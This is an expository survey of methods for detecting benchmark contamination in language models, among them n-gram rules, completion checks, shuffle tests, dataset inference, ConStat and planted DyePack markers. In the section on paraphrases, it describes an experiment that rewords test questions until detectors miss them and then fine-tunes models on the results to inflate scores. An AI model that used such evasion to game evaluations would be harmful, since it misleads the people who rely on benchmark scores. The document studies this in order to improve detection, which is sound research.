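- Normalization. Many searches ignore capitals and punctuation. If this one doesn't, the capital "A" and the comma after "morning" break up the match, and the longest shared run is five words. If it does, the run is ten words long.
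- The value of n. The question contains ten 8-grams and five 13-grams. After normalization, the training sentence contains three of the 8-grams and none of the 13-grams.
- The required share. Some rules flag a question for a single shared n-gram, while others require a minimum share of it to match. Here only 30% of the 8-grams match, but together they cover 59% of the words.

Developers have chosen very different settings. The GPT-3 team flagged an item if it shared a single n-gram with the training data, with n between 8 and 13 depending on the benchmark, according to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. That rule flags the baker question at n = 8 but not at n = 13. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two later rules. The rule for PaLM, a Google model, requires 70% of an item's 8-grams to match, so it does not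 flag the baker question. The rule for Llama 2 measures the share of tokens in matching runs of more than 10 tokens, then sorts items into overlapping groups such as "clean" and "dirty".

The share of documents that an n-gram check flags can depend heavily on its settings. Jiang and colleagues compared a sample of web text and other documents with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A Llama 2-style rule with n = 6 flagged 76% of the documents at a threshold of 70% and 43% at a threshold of 80%. A PaLM-style rule with n = 5 and a threshold of 70% flagged less than 0.01%.

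### Matches that are not leaks

Any corpus that includes Wikipedia will contain many of SQuAD's passages, even if it contains none of the questions or answers. *Latxa* (2024), a paper on an open Basque language model, reports this problem with QNLI, another benchmark that takes its passages from Wikipedia. Overlap was substantial even for long n-grams, so raising n would not have helped. The paper does not count these items as contaminated, because it did not find the questions and answers alongside the passages.

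Multiple-choice questions cause a different kind of false positive. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, show two unrelated algebra questions from MMLU that match because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". They also tested a 10-gram search on matching and random pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects. They report F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error:

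F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

For exact copies, the scores were 0.926 in algebra, 1 in sociology and 0.816 in US history. If the search caught all 100 copies in each subject, as it should have, it also flagged about 16 of 100 random pairs in algebra, none in sociology and 45 in history. These rates apply to pairs of questions from the same subject. A real search compares each question with millions of documents, and although most are on other topics, each adds another chance of an accidental match.

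### Paraphrases and translations

Suppose the training data instead contains this version of the baker question: "Every morning a baker sells a dozen loaves, and every afternoon another nine. What is the total for six days?" A model that learns to solve it can solve the original, but the two versions share at most three consecutive words. A Spanish version, "Un panadero vende doce panes cada mañana y nueve cada tarde", shares no words with the original. Setting n to 3 would catch the English paraphrase, but it would also flag a large amount of unrelated web text.

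In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested whether training on reworded or translated test questions could raise a model's scores. They had a language model produce these versions, then fine-tuned open models on them.

| Benchmark and model | Original model | Fine-tuned on altered questions | Fine-tuned on exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 13B, reworded in English | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
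| MMLU, Llama 2 13B, translated into Chinese | 54.8 | 80.9 | 100 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B, reworded | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B, reworded in Python | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B, translated into C | 36.0 | 48.2 | 100 |

The 10-gram search found none of the reworded or translated MMLU questions in the test pairs, partly because the rewriting procedure tried again whenever a detector such as an n-gram search recognized the new version. The result shows that the search is easy to evade, but not how often it would miss an accidental paraphrase.

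The score gains are also a poor guide to the effect of ordinary leaks. The models were fine-tuned for 16 passes over the altered MMLU questions, with no clean copy fine-tuned on other material for comparison. Hubble's paraphrase models, which were pretrained on data that included reworded MMLU questions, did not improve.

### Near-duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Yang and colleagues proposed a two-step search for paraphrases. A program first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the training texts whose embeddings are closest to each question's. A language model then judges whether any of these texts is a version of the question. On the MMLU pairs, this method had F1 scores of at least 0.94.

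Spiesberger and colleagues applied a similar method to Olmo 3's public training data, including all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. They then measured the share of duplicate pairs that various published filters would have removed.

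| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's rule, a shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

If all these pairs count as contamination, each filter has a false-negative rate above 93%. These figures may slightly overstate the filters' usual error, because the Olmo team had already removed benchmark matches from part of the data, leaving fewer easy cases to catch.

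The language model that judged the pairs also made mistakes. On 190 hand-labeled pairs, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a special case of the other and wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. A second, stronger model then reviewed the pairs the first had accepted.

Even a low rate of wrong acceptances matters, because the judge examined at least 100 candidates per problem and one acceptance was enough to count the problem as having a duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted 1.4% of candidates, about 76% of problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. Some of the duplicates are certainly real, since the judge accepted 60% to 85% of the most similar pairs, but the 76% figure is less reliable than it looks. The MBPP result is more reliable, because the judge accepted about 40% of the sampled pairs.

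It is also debatable whether all of these pairs are leaks. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains another function that does the same. Programmers often write such functions, and a model that has learned from them has arguably learned to program. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* makes a similar point about factual questions, which a model can answer only if the fact was in its training data.

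ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, is a clear case of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of its test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and had a procedure for removing benchmark items from its data. It has since fixed the error. An n-gram rule catches exact copies only if someone runs it on the right data and against the right benchmarks.

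### Do flagged items get higher scores?

Developers often check whether contamination matters by comparing scores on flagged and unflagged items. Jiang and colleagues tested this check in 2024 by pretraining a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 3.3 billion tokens, with and without deliberately added benchmark items. Adding the SQuAD passages, questions and answers raised its SQuAD score from 9.1 to 11.5 out of 100. But when they sorted the SQuAD items by the Llama 2 rule, the contaminated model scored 9.9 on the "clean" items and 10.2 on the "dirty" ones. A developer might take that small gap as proof that contamination had no effect.

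The comparison failed because the model had also trained on the "clean" items. However, the comparison does not directly test the n-gram rule. Each category had the same number of items for both models, so the labels apparently came from the corpus before the insertions. A search of the contaminated corpus would have found the inserted copies.

Jiang and colleagues also removed flagged documents from the corpus and trained new models on the rest. Scores did not fall consistently, even in some cases where this removed more than 30% of the tokens. They conclude that many of those documents were not really contaminated. That is plausible, but the models were so weak that their scores had little room to fall. On MMLU, they scored about 23%, slightly below random guessing.

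*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* uses scores to choose the search settings themselves. For each setting, the study calculates an estimated performance gain:

gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items marked clean.

When a setting flags more items, the study counts the extra items as real contamination if the gain also rises and as false positives if the gain falls. It applied this test to 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families.

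Searches with n above 8 tokens missed items on almost every benchmark. For the largest Llama model on PIQA, a search found some overlap in 67.9% of items at n = 8 but only 33.8% at n = 10, and the extra items found at n = 8 also increased the gain. Ignoring n-grams that occurred only once in the training data had a similar drawback.

The best rule overall counted only the longest matching run in each item. It found a significant gain for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for three rules that added up all the matches. Adding up matches can make a math problem look contaminated because several stock phrases in it, such as "to make every square inch of the", also appear in unrelated documents.

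This method may overstate the effect of contamination. Questions that share text with the web may be easier, which would produce a gain without any contamination, and choosing the threshold with the most significant gain will tend to exaggerate it. The study also calls a flagged item a "false positive" if it did not help the model, even if its text was in the training data. Exposure does not always help. Jiang and colleagues found, for example, that scores on several benchmarks rose with the number of copies up to about 10 and then fell, and at 20 copies were sometimes below the clean model's score.

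Inserting fragments of different lengths into a model's training data would show how much matching text it takes to raise the model's benchmark score. The released contaminated models were mostly trained on whole test items, which any reasonable n-gram rule can find.

### Asking the model to finish the question

A completion check works even when the training data is secret. The version in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) starts from five evenly spaced points in the question and its answer options, and measures how often the model produces the next n tokens exactly.

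Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this kind of test flags clean questions. Anand gave seven open models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the words in each MATH-500 problem and had them continue with the most likely token at every step. An exact match requires the continuation to begin with the whole missing part, ignoring minor formatting. A looser criterion uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

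ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the length of the LCS divided by the number of words in the continuation, and R is its length divided by the number of words in the real ending. Anand cut the continuation to the length of the real ending and flagged scores of at least 0.75.

The first 60% of the baker question is ten words, which leaves "afternoon. How many loaves in six days?" If the model writes "seven" instead of "six", the other six words still match and ROUGE-L is 0.86. The looser criterion therefore flags the question, even though the model got the only unpredictable word wrong.

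To measure false positives, Anand used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Exact match flagged none of the AIME problems at 40% or 60%, but 8.6% at 80%. ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is all that remains after 80% of the text. A few of the 2025 problems may have been online before some of the models finished training, but the 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, and exact match still flagged 6.2% of them at 80%.

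Anand's 95% interval of 0% to 0.9% is probably too narrow. It treats the 420 combinations of model and problem as separate trials, but an ending that one model can guess is probably easier for the others to guess too. In the extreme case, where the models all guess the same endings, there would be only 60 independent trials, and zero flags would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 5%. AIME problems are also usually longer than those in MATH-500, so showing a model the same percentage of the problem leaves more text to guess.

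On MATH-500, flags were much more common when little text was missing. These are the shares of problems flagged by ROUGE-L at 60%:

| Model | 8 words or fewer missing | 9 to 14 | 15 to 24 | 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 0% |

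Some of the flags on short endings could be correct, since short endings are also easier to reproduce for a model that memorized the problem. Stock phrases explained 21% of the flags, less than the 30% or more that Anand had expected. More often, the ending could be inferred from the rest of the problem, for example because the ending repeated an earlier quantity.

Comparing models on the same problem can remove many of these flags. Anand kept a flag only if the median ROUGE-L score of models from other families was below 0.5. This cut Qwen2.5-7B's flag rate from 22.6% to 11.4% and Olmo 3's from 8.0% to 1.6%. However, it also removes correct flags when models from several families were trained on the same problem.

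### What completion checks miss

Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of the text, withholding at least 15 words, and counting only exact completions. These settings reduce false positives, but they don't help detect contamination when the model can't recite the text. Earlier researchers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly from the first 60%. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a fine-tuned version of that model, completed only 2.6%. Later training may have removed the recitation but kept some of the score gain, though Anand's experiment can't confirm this.

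Anand also tested whether flags were linked to exposure in Olmo 3, using two searchable collections as stand-ins for its training data. ROUGE-L flagged 1 of 28 problems with a 15-word passage in one collection, DCLM-Baseline, and 16 of 163 problems with no such passage in either. It therefore did not flag the problems with likely exposure more often. But the Olmo team had removed some benchmark matches before training, so nobody knows exactly which problems the model trained on, and Anand could not calculate a false-negative rate.

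Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, had better information about exposure, but tested Wikipedia passages instead of benchmark questions. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the exposed passages and about 1.8% of the clean ones. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the exposed passages and one of the 5,000 clean ones (0.02%). The longer test therefore missed more than 99% of the exposed passages, and its only apparent false positive was text the model had in fact trained on.

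The true false-positive rates could be somewhat higher, as with other splits by date, because the clean passages came from 2024 and the exposed ones from 2021 to 2023.

Cooper and colleagues propose setting the threshold from matched controls. If N clean texts resemble the suspect text and go through the same test, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect text) / (N + 1).

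With 99 controls, a text that beats all of them has a p-value of 0.01. If the controls are a fair match, a threshold of p ≤ 0.01 wrongly flags a clean text at most 1% of the time. This limit applies to each text separately, so testing many texts will still produce some false flags.

They also used this method with the probability of the exact continuation, which gives a finer score than a yes-or-no match. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the share of exposed passages flagged exceeded that rate by 2.64 percentage points for 50-token endings and 1.06 points for 10-token endings. The longer endings gave better evidence even though the model rarely reproduced them.

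Probabilities can also reveal memorized text that would almost never appear in the output. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than it gave any passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding quotations of older text. Only 12.3% of the book would probably have appeared word for word within 100,000 attempts, so an auditor who sees only the output would miss most of the remaining memorized text.

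### Sampling many continuations

A completion check can also give partial credit and try many times. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, gave models the first half of each text and usually sampled 50 continuations. They scored each continuation by its coverage:

coverage = words of the real ending inside a shared run of at least L words / all words of the real ending.

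In the baker example, the continuation with "seven" has a coverage of 5/7, or 0.71, when L is 3. The final score combines the samples' coverage values, for instance by taking the highest.

This detector had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4 on WikiMIA-24, which compares old Wikipedia articles with articles on new subjects. The AUROC fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared old and new versions of the same articles, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from differences in subject. On this harder test, AUROCs across ten models ranged from 0.55 to 0.64. If scores are normally distributed, the detector would catch roughly 7% to 13% of the exposed texts at a 5% false-positive rate.

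The detector did better on the fine-tuning data of TÜLU, a family of open models, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85. Plain loss scored higher, at 0.77 to 0.92. The clean examples came from datasets that the TÜLU developers had considered but not used, so differences between the datasets may explain part of these results.

Hallinan and colleagues favor the highest score because they think a model is unlikely to accurately reproduce a text it never trained on. Anand's results suggest that this assumption is risky for short endings, and taking the best of 50 attempts makes a chance match more likely.

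### Models that could supply the missing error rates

Some researchers have tested output-based detectors on models with known fine-tuning data. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) fine-tuned CodeLlama on HumanEval mixed with 50,000 other code examples, and built a dataset to test a detector that examines the distribution of a model's outputs. But nobody seems to have published a completion test of benchmark questions that reports false negatives by duplicate count and by the length of the missing text.

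Several released models would allow it. Anand suggests OLMo 2 because its full training data is searchable, although the problems that appear in that data may be more popular or predictable than the rest. The retrained OLMo-2-1B from Bordt and Pawelczyk avoids this bias for the questions they inserted. Gaperon's Garlic models could show whether the test works when a model has trained on a benchmark hundreds of times.

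The 8-billion-parameter Hubble models are probably the best choice, since they have randomly assigned duplicate counts and a clean twin. PopQA's questions are too short for a fair test, but many MMLU and HellaSwag items are long enough to leave 15 words or more for the model to complete. Running the test on the contaminated model would give the false-negative rate at each duplicate count, and running it on the twin would give the false-positive rate on the same questions.

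## How often do tests of a whole benchmark err?

A whole-benchmark test can detect a leak too faint to see in any single question. How often it errs depends mostly on what the auditor compares the benchmark with. If the comparison comes from a random draw, such as a shuffled copy of the same questions, the auditor can calculate the false-positive rate in advance. Tests without such a draw have erred much more often. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran three of them on 25 models and got the right verdict in only 201 of 335 cases.

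### Why pooling helps

Suppose a detector's scores on clean questions have a standard deviation of σ, and exposure raises the average score by Δ. The ratio e = Δ/σ is the strength of the signal. If a share α of a benchmark's m questions leaked, the benchmark's average score rises by αΔ. The random variation in that average has a standard deviation of only σ/√m, because the quirks of individual questions partly cancel out. Measured in these smaller units, the rise is

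α · e · √m.

On the largest Hubble model, Min-K%++ had an AUROC of 0.580 for MMLU questions with one copy in the training data. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, e, the gap between the average scores of leaked and unleaked questions, is about 0.29 standard deviations, which is almost useless for judging one question. But if all 1,000 questions in a benchmark leaked, their average score would shift by about 9 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

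Partial leaks are harder to find. If 100 of the 1,000 questions leaked, the shift is 0.9 standard deviations, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag the benchmark about 23% of the time. With four copies of each leaked question instead of one, the detection rate rises to about 87%.

These figures are for an auditor who knows what the average would have been without the leak. Nobody knows that for a closed model, and the tests below differ mainly in how they work around not knowing it.

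### Shuffling the questions

The order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this order as evidence of contamination. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and so may give the published order a higher probability than other orders.

An author who shuffles three questions before publishing them as a benchmark picks one of six possible orders at random. A clean model may well give those orders different probabilities, for instance because similar questions are easier to predict side by side. But the shuffle didn't depend on the model, so the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth by probability, and it ranks first by luck one time in six.

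A dataset is exchangeable if every order of its items was equally likely. A thousand questions have too many orders to check them all, so the auditor draws random shuffles. The auditor computes the p-value with Cooper and colleagues' formula, using shuffles in place of matched controls. If the dataset is exchangeable, a threshold of p ≤ 0.05 wrongly flags a clean model at most 5% of the time, whatever the model's biases.

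With 100 shuffles, however, p can't fall below about 0.01. The published order must also beat nearly all the shuffles, some of which the model may find easy to predict for unrelated reasons. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which cuts the file into shards of neighboring questions, such as 50 shards of 20. For each shard i, the auditor computes

sᵢ = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of shuffled orders.

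A t-test then checks whether the average of sᵢ over the shards is above zero. The published order now only has to score higher than the average shuffle fairly consistently, so p can become extremely small. The drawbacks are that the false-positive rate is only approximately right and the proof assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution.

To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, mostly Wikipedia text, plus ten test sets of 500 to 1,533 questions. They shuffled each test set first, so that the guarantee would hold. The sharded test gave these results:

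| Copies of the test set | Test sets | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.156, 0.478, 0.462 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 1.96 × 10⁻¹¹, 3.43 × 10⁻¹³, effectively zero |
| 50 | PIQA and two MMLU subjects | effectively zero |
| 100 | One MMLU subject | effectively zero |

At the usual 5% significance level, the test missed all three test sets with one copy and detected all seven with ten or more. In further runs with one to seven copies, it began to detect some test sets at two copies, and Oren and colleagues put the detection threshold at around four. Since a single copy was enough to raise some scores in *Hubble*, the test can miss leaks that raise scores.

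The test also finds only leaks that keep the questions in order. The Hubble team inserted each question at its own random place in the training data, so the model would assign the published order no higher probability than any other, even for questions with 256 copies. The test would also miss a leak into fine-tuning data if the developer shuffled the examples.

### When the published order isn't random

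The false-positive guarantee depends on the benchmark's questions having been shuffled before publication, which most benchmark authors never documented. If a file numbers its questions or groups them by topic, even an uncontaminated model may assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

Oren and colleagues checked for this with BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. On seven common benchmarks its p-values ranged from 0.236 to 0.975, so none of those files had an order that would trigger the test by itself. On MMLU, however, the test flagged BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, on 14 of the 57 subject files. If a flag meant p below 0.05, chance would explain only about six of these.

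They dropped the 14 files and combined the p-values for the rest, which gave 0.014 for Llama 2 7B and 0.011 for Mistral 7B. They treat these results as suggestive, since the test's guarantee no longer holds when files are removed after looking at results. On the other seven benchmarks, the lowest of 28 p-values for four open models was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy. If every model were clean, the lowest of 28 p-values would still be that small about 3% of the time.

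Benchmark authors could prevent the problem by shuffling their questions before release and saying so. The contaminated models Oren and colleagues released also serve as a public challenge to find a test that can detect a single copy. Their leaderboard is for methods that give valid p-values, and it ranks entries by average log p-value. The three tests Zarzecki and colleagues examined use other kinds of comparison.

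### Comparing a benchmark with other text

LLM Dataset Inference needs a second set of texts, from the same distribution as the suspect set, that the model never trained on. It computes several membership scores for every text, such as perplexity and the zlib ratio. It uses half of the data to learn the weighted combination of scores that best separates the two sets. A t-test on the other half checks whether the suspect set looks more like training data than the second set does, usually with a threshold of p < 0.1.

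Outside auditors rarely have a clean set from the same distribution, so Post-Hoc Dataset Inference makes one. The auditor fine-tunes a language model on some of the suspect texts and has it write new endings for the others. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated ones as the clean set. Since generated text may be recognizable, the auditor trains one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus membership scores. The test flags the benchmark only if adding the membership scores significantly improves the separation between the two sets.

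CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, avoids a comparison set altogether. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure the model's average log-probability on each text twice, once alone and once after another text from the same dataset. An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps, because it reveals the format and style. If the model has memorized the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt recall. The score is

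S = share of texts that become less predictable after the example.

Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a red flag. Most datasets that a model never trained on scored below 20%, but some reached 60%.

Zawalski and colleagues report that CoDeC distinguishes training datasets from others with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for plain loss. That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the clean datasets were newer than the exposed ones, as in WikiMIA, and often of a different kind. Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative about benchmarks. After they fine-tuned Pythia on MMLU questions, CoDeC also gave very high scores to MMLU questions they had held back. They consider this sensitivity useful, because training on related data can inflate benchmark scores too, and they warn that a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the dataset itself was in the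 training data. But many developers legitimately train on a benchmark's practice questions, so CoDeC could flag a test set that never leaked.

### Three tests on 25 models

Zarzecki and colleagues chose models with documented training data: four Pythia models, three versions of OLMo 2, seven medical models and eleven models from PLLuM, a Polish family. In most cases they asked whether the model had trained on one particular split of a dataset, such as the training questions or the test questions. Adding up their published verdicts, with inconclusive ones counted as wrong, gives:

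| Test | Right verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |

About two thirds of the 335 cases were clean, so a rule that always answered "clean" would have been right more often than the three tests combined, though it would never have caught a leak. Because overall accuracy doesn't reflect that failure, it is better to look at false alarms and missed leaks separately.

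LLM Dataset Inference missed 25 of 48 exposed sets and flagged 14 of 96 clean ones. Its overall false-positive rate was 15%, close to the 10% that the threshold allows. All 14 errors were among the 24 training splits that the model had not trained on, where the false-positive rate was 58%. The test flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, for all three OLMo 2 models, which had trained on neither. It also flagged one PLLuM training set for all eleven PLLuM models, including five base models that had never trained on it.

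The likely reason is that a benchmark's training and test questions differ in difficulty or style. The test assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, which may not be true of the official splits. Its lack of false positives on the 72 held-out splits is only weak evidence that it is reliable, because a difference in style that makes the training questions score as more familiar than the test questions would not cause a one-sided test to flag the test questions.

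Post-Hoc Dataset Inference missed 18 of 19 exposed sets. With 2,000 texts per set, the generator wrote such poor endings that a classifier could tell them from real ones by the text alone, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Membership scores therefore added little. On Hacker News posts, the test flagged the held-out split for all four Pythia models but never flagged the real training split.

Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the Pythia part of the experiment with endings from a generator trained on nearly the full datasets. The generated text became almost indistinguishable from the original, and the number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, with no false positives. So the method can work, but it needs far more text than a benchmark of a thousand questions contains.

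CoDeC flagged all 32 Pile sets, though Pythia had trained on only half of them. On OLMo 2, it also failed to separate GSM8K's practice questions, which were in the fine-tuning data, from its test questions, which the developers had reserved for evaluation. It flagged the practice questions for one of three models and the test questions for two. But averaged over many datasets, its scores were higher for pretraining sources than for benchmarks that the developers used only for evaluation, so CoDeC seems to measure familiarity with a kind of text. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest using it to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers.

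All three tests used default settings, and careful tuning might improve the results. An auditor of a closed model couldn't do much tuning, though, because it requires cases with known answers.

### Comparing scores across models

An auditor who sees only a model's answers can still compare its scores on different benchmarks. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect, as a benchmark score higher than the model's score on a similar "reference benchmark" would predict. The reference benchmark may be a reworded copy of the original, a set of newly generated questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill.

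The reference may also be harder or easier than the original, so a raw difference between the two scores means little. ConStat corrects for this with about 20 reference models that take both tests. It matches the scores by rank, so that the fifth-highest score on the reference benchmark corresponds to the fifth-highest on the original, and fits a smooth curve H through the matched pairs. Then

estimated inflation = benchmark score − H(reference score).

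In the paper's example, a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually gets 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. To compute a p-value, ConStat resamples the questions and the reference models many times and measures how much the estimate varies.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 deliberately contaminated models, which they made by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on benchmark questions. Of these, 46 had trained on the original wording and the rest on reworded versions. Comparison with a reworded benchmark detected 89.1% of the 46. Comparison with newly generated questions detected 98.4% of all 61, missing one model whose score was inflated by only about 5 points. The best item-level detector found 84.8% of the 46 and 70.5% of all 61, even with thresholds tuned on questions known to be clean.

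Each model had trained on only half of a benchmark, so the gap between its scores on the two halves showed the true inflation. ConStat's estimates tracked this gap closely, with an r² of 0.94. This is an advantage over the other tests, which don't estimate how much a leak raises scores.

The main text gives no false-positive rate for models known to be clean, so the high detection rates are hard to judge. Some flags clearly have causes other than contamination. With MathQA as the reference benchmark, ConStat estimated that Phi-2's score on GSM8K was inflated by 39 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the difference in format caused this, because models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K but must answer MathQA with a single token.

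ConStat can also miss exposure that helps a model as much on new questions as on the benchmark's own. Exposure to near-duplicates of MuSR questions had this effect in the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, so a comparison with fresh questions of the same kind would probably show no inflation. That result is correct by ConStat's definition, but an auditor who wants to know whether the test set leaked would count it as a false negative.

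### Planting markers before release

Benchmark authors can prepare for a leak by adding a few trick questions. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds an odd phrase such as "Trust your intuition" to some questions and labels them all with the same randomly chosen answer, whether or not it is correct. A model that trains on the leaked benchmark may learn to give that answer whenever the phrase appears.

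Suppose there are B such phrases and K possible answers. For each phrase, the auditor finds the model's most common answer and checks whether it matches the planted one. A clean model may well have habits, such as choosing option A when uncertain. But the author drew the planted answers at random, so each phrase has exactly a 1 in K chance of matching, independently of the others. The probability that a clean model matches at least τ of them is

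false-positive rate = Σ (from i = τ to B) of C(B, i) · (1/K)ⁱ · (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ,

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B.

With one phrase and ten options, a clean model matches 10% of the time. Two of the five clean models that Cheng and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, did match. With eight phrases, the chance of seven or more matches is about 7 in 10 million.

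Power was also high in their experiments. They fine-tuned five models for one pass over a test set in which a tenth of the questions carried markers. With eight phrases, every contaminated model matched at least seven on MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, another multiple-choice benchmark, and no clean model matched more than one. Markers worked less well on Alpaca, a set of open-ended tasks, where the planted answer was a particular opening sentence. Four models matched all eight phrases, but Llama 2 7B matched only four. The formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.50% for four matches, although the paper reports 5.02%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

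One pass of fine-tuning exposes a model to the file in concentrated form. A model that saw the same file once among trillions of pretraining tokens might not learn the phrases. A developer could also find and remove the markers, or train the model out of the habit. Cheng and colleagues therefore promise a limit on false accusations but no minimum detection rate. The method also doesn't work on existing benchmarks, because they contain no planted markers.

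### How large must a leak be?

When a test finds nothing, the auditor needs to know how large a leak must be for the test to detect it. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) answers this with α · e · √m, the same quantity that explains why pooling helps.

A test with a 5% false-positive rate flags a benchmark if its average score is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the clean average. To cross that line 80% of the time, the expected shift must be about 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, or 2.486 in total by their rounding. Setting α · e · √m equal to 2.486 gives the smallest exposed fraction that the test can reliably detect:

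α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m).

With e = 0.5 and m = 1,000, √m is 31.6 and e√m is 15.8, so α_min is 0.157. About 16% of the questions, or 157 of them, must have leaked. Shihab and colleagues give these values for other cases:

| Signal strength e | 100 questions | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
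| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

Because of the square root, detecting a leak half as large requires four times as many questions. For e = 0.5, detecting a 5% leak requires nearly 10,000 questions, and few benchmarks have that many.

The table also assumes that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. If it comes from n clean questions instead, m in the formula becomes

m_eff = 1 / (1/m + 1/n).

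With 1,000 suspect questions and 250 clean ones, m_eff is 200, and the smallest detectable leak at e = 0.5 grows from 16% to 35%. Adding suspect questions hardly helps, because m_eff cannot exceed 250.

A better detector raises e, but only up to a point. Shihab and colleagues define a quantity ρ (the square root of the chi-square divergence) that measures how much the model's responses to exposed and clean questions differ in every respect the auditor can observe. No score can have an e above ρ, and every possible test satisfies

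false-positive rate + false-negative rate ≥ 1 − ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1).

If ρ is 0.5 and 10 of 1,000 questions leaked, no test with a 5% false-positive rate can have more than 13% power. This limit assumes that the model's responses to different questions are independent and that training on some questions doesn't change its responses to the rest. It applies only to evidence from the model's behavior, not to searches of the training data.

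### Planning a test by formula or by simulation

Turned around, the formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a leak of a given size:

m ≈ (2.486 / (αe))².

Shihab and colleagues checked the formula on twelve combinations of a small model and a text source. They split Wikipedia or news articles at random into two groups of 700, continued training the model on four copies of each text in one group, and measured e on part of the data. Nine combinations passed the validity checks, which included a blind baseline. For each of the nine, they used the formula to calculate how many texts should give 80% power when a fifth of the texts were exposed.

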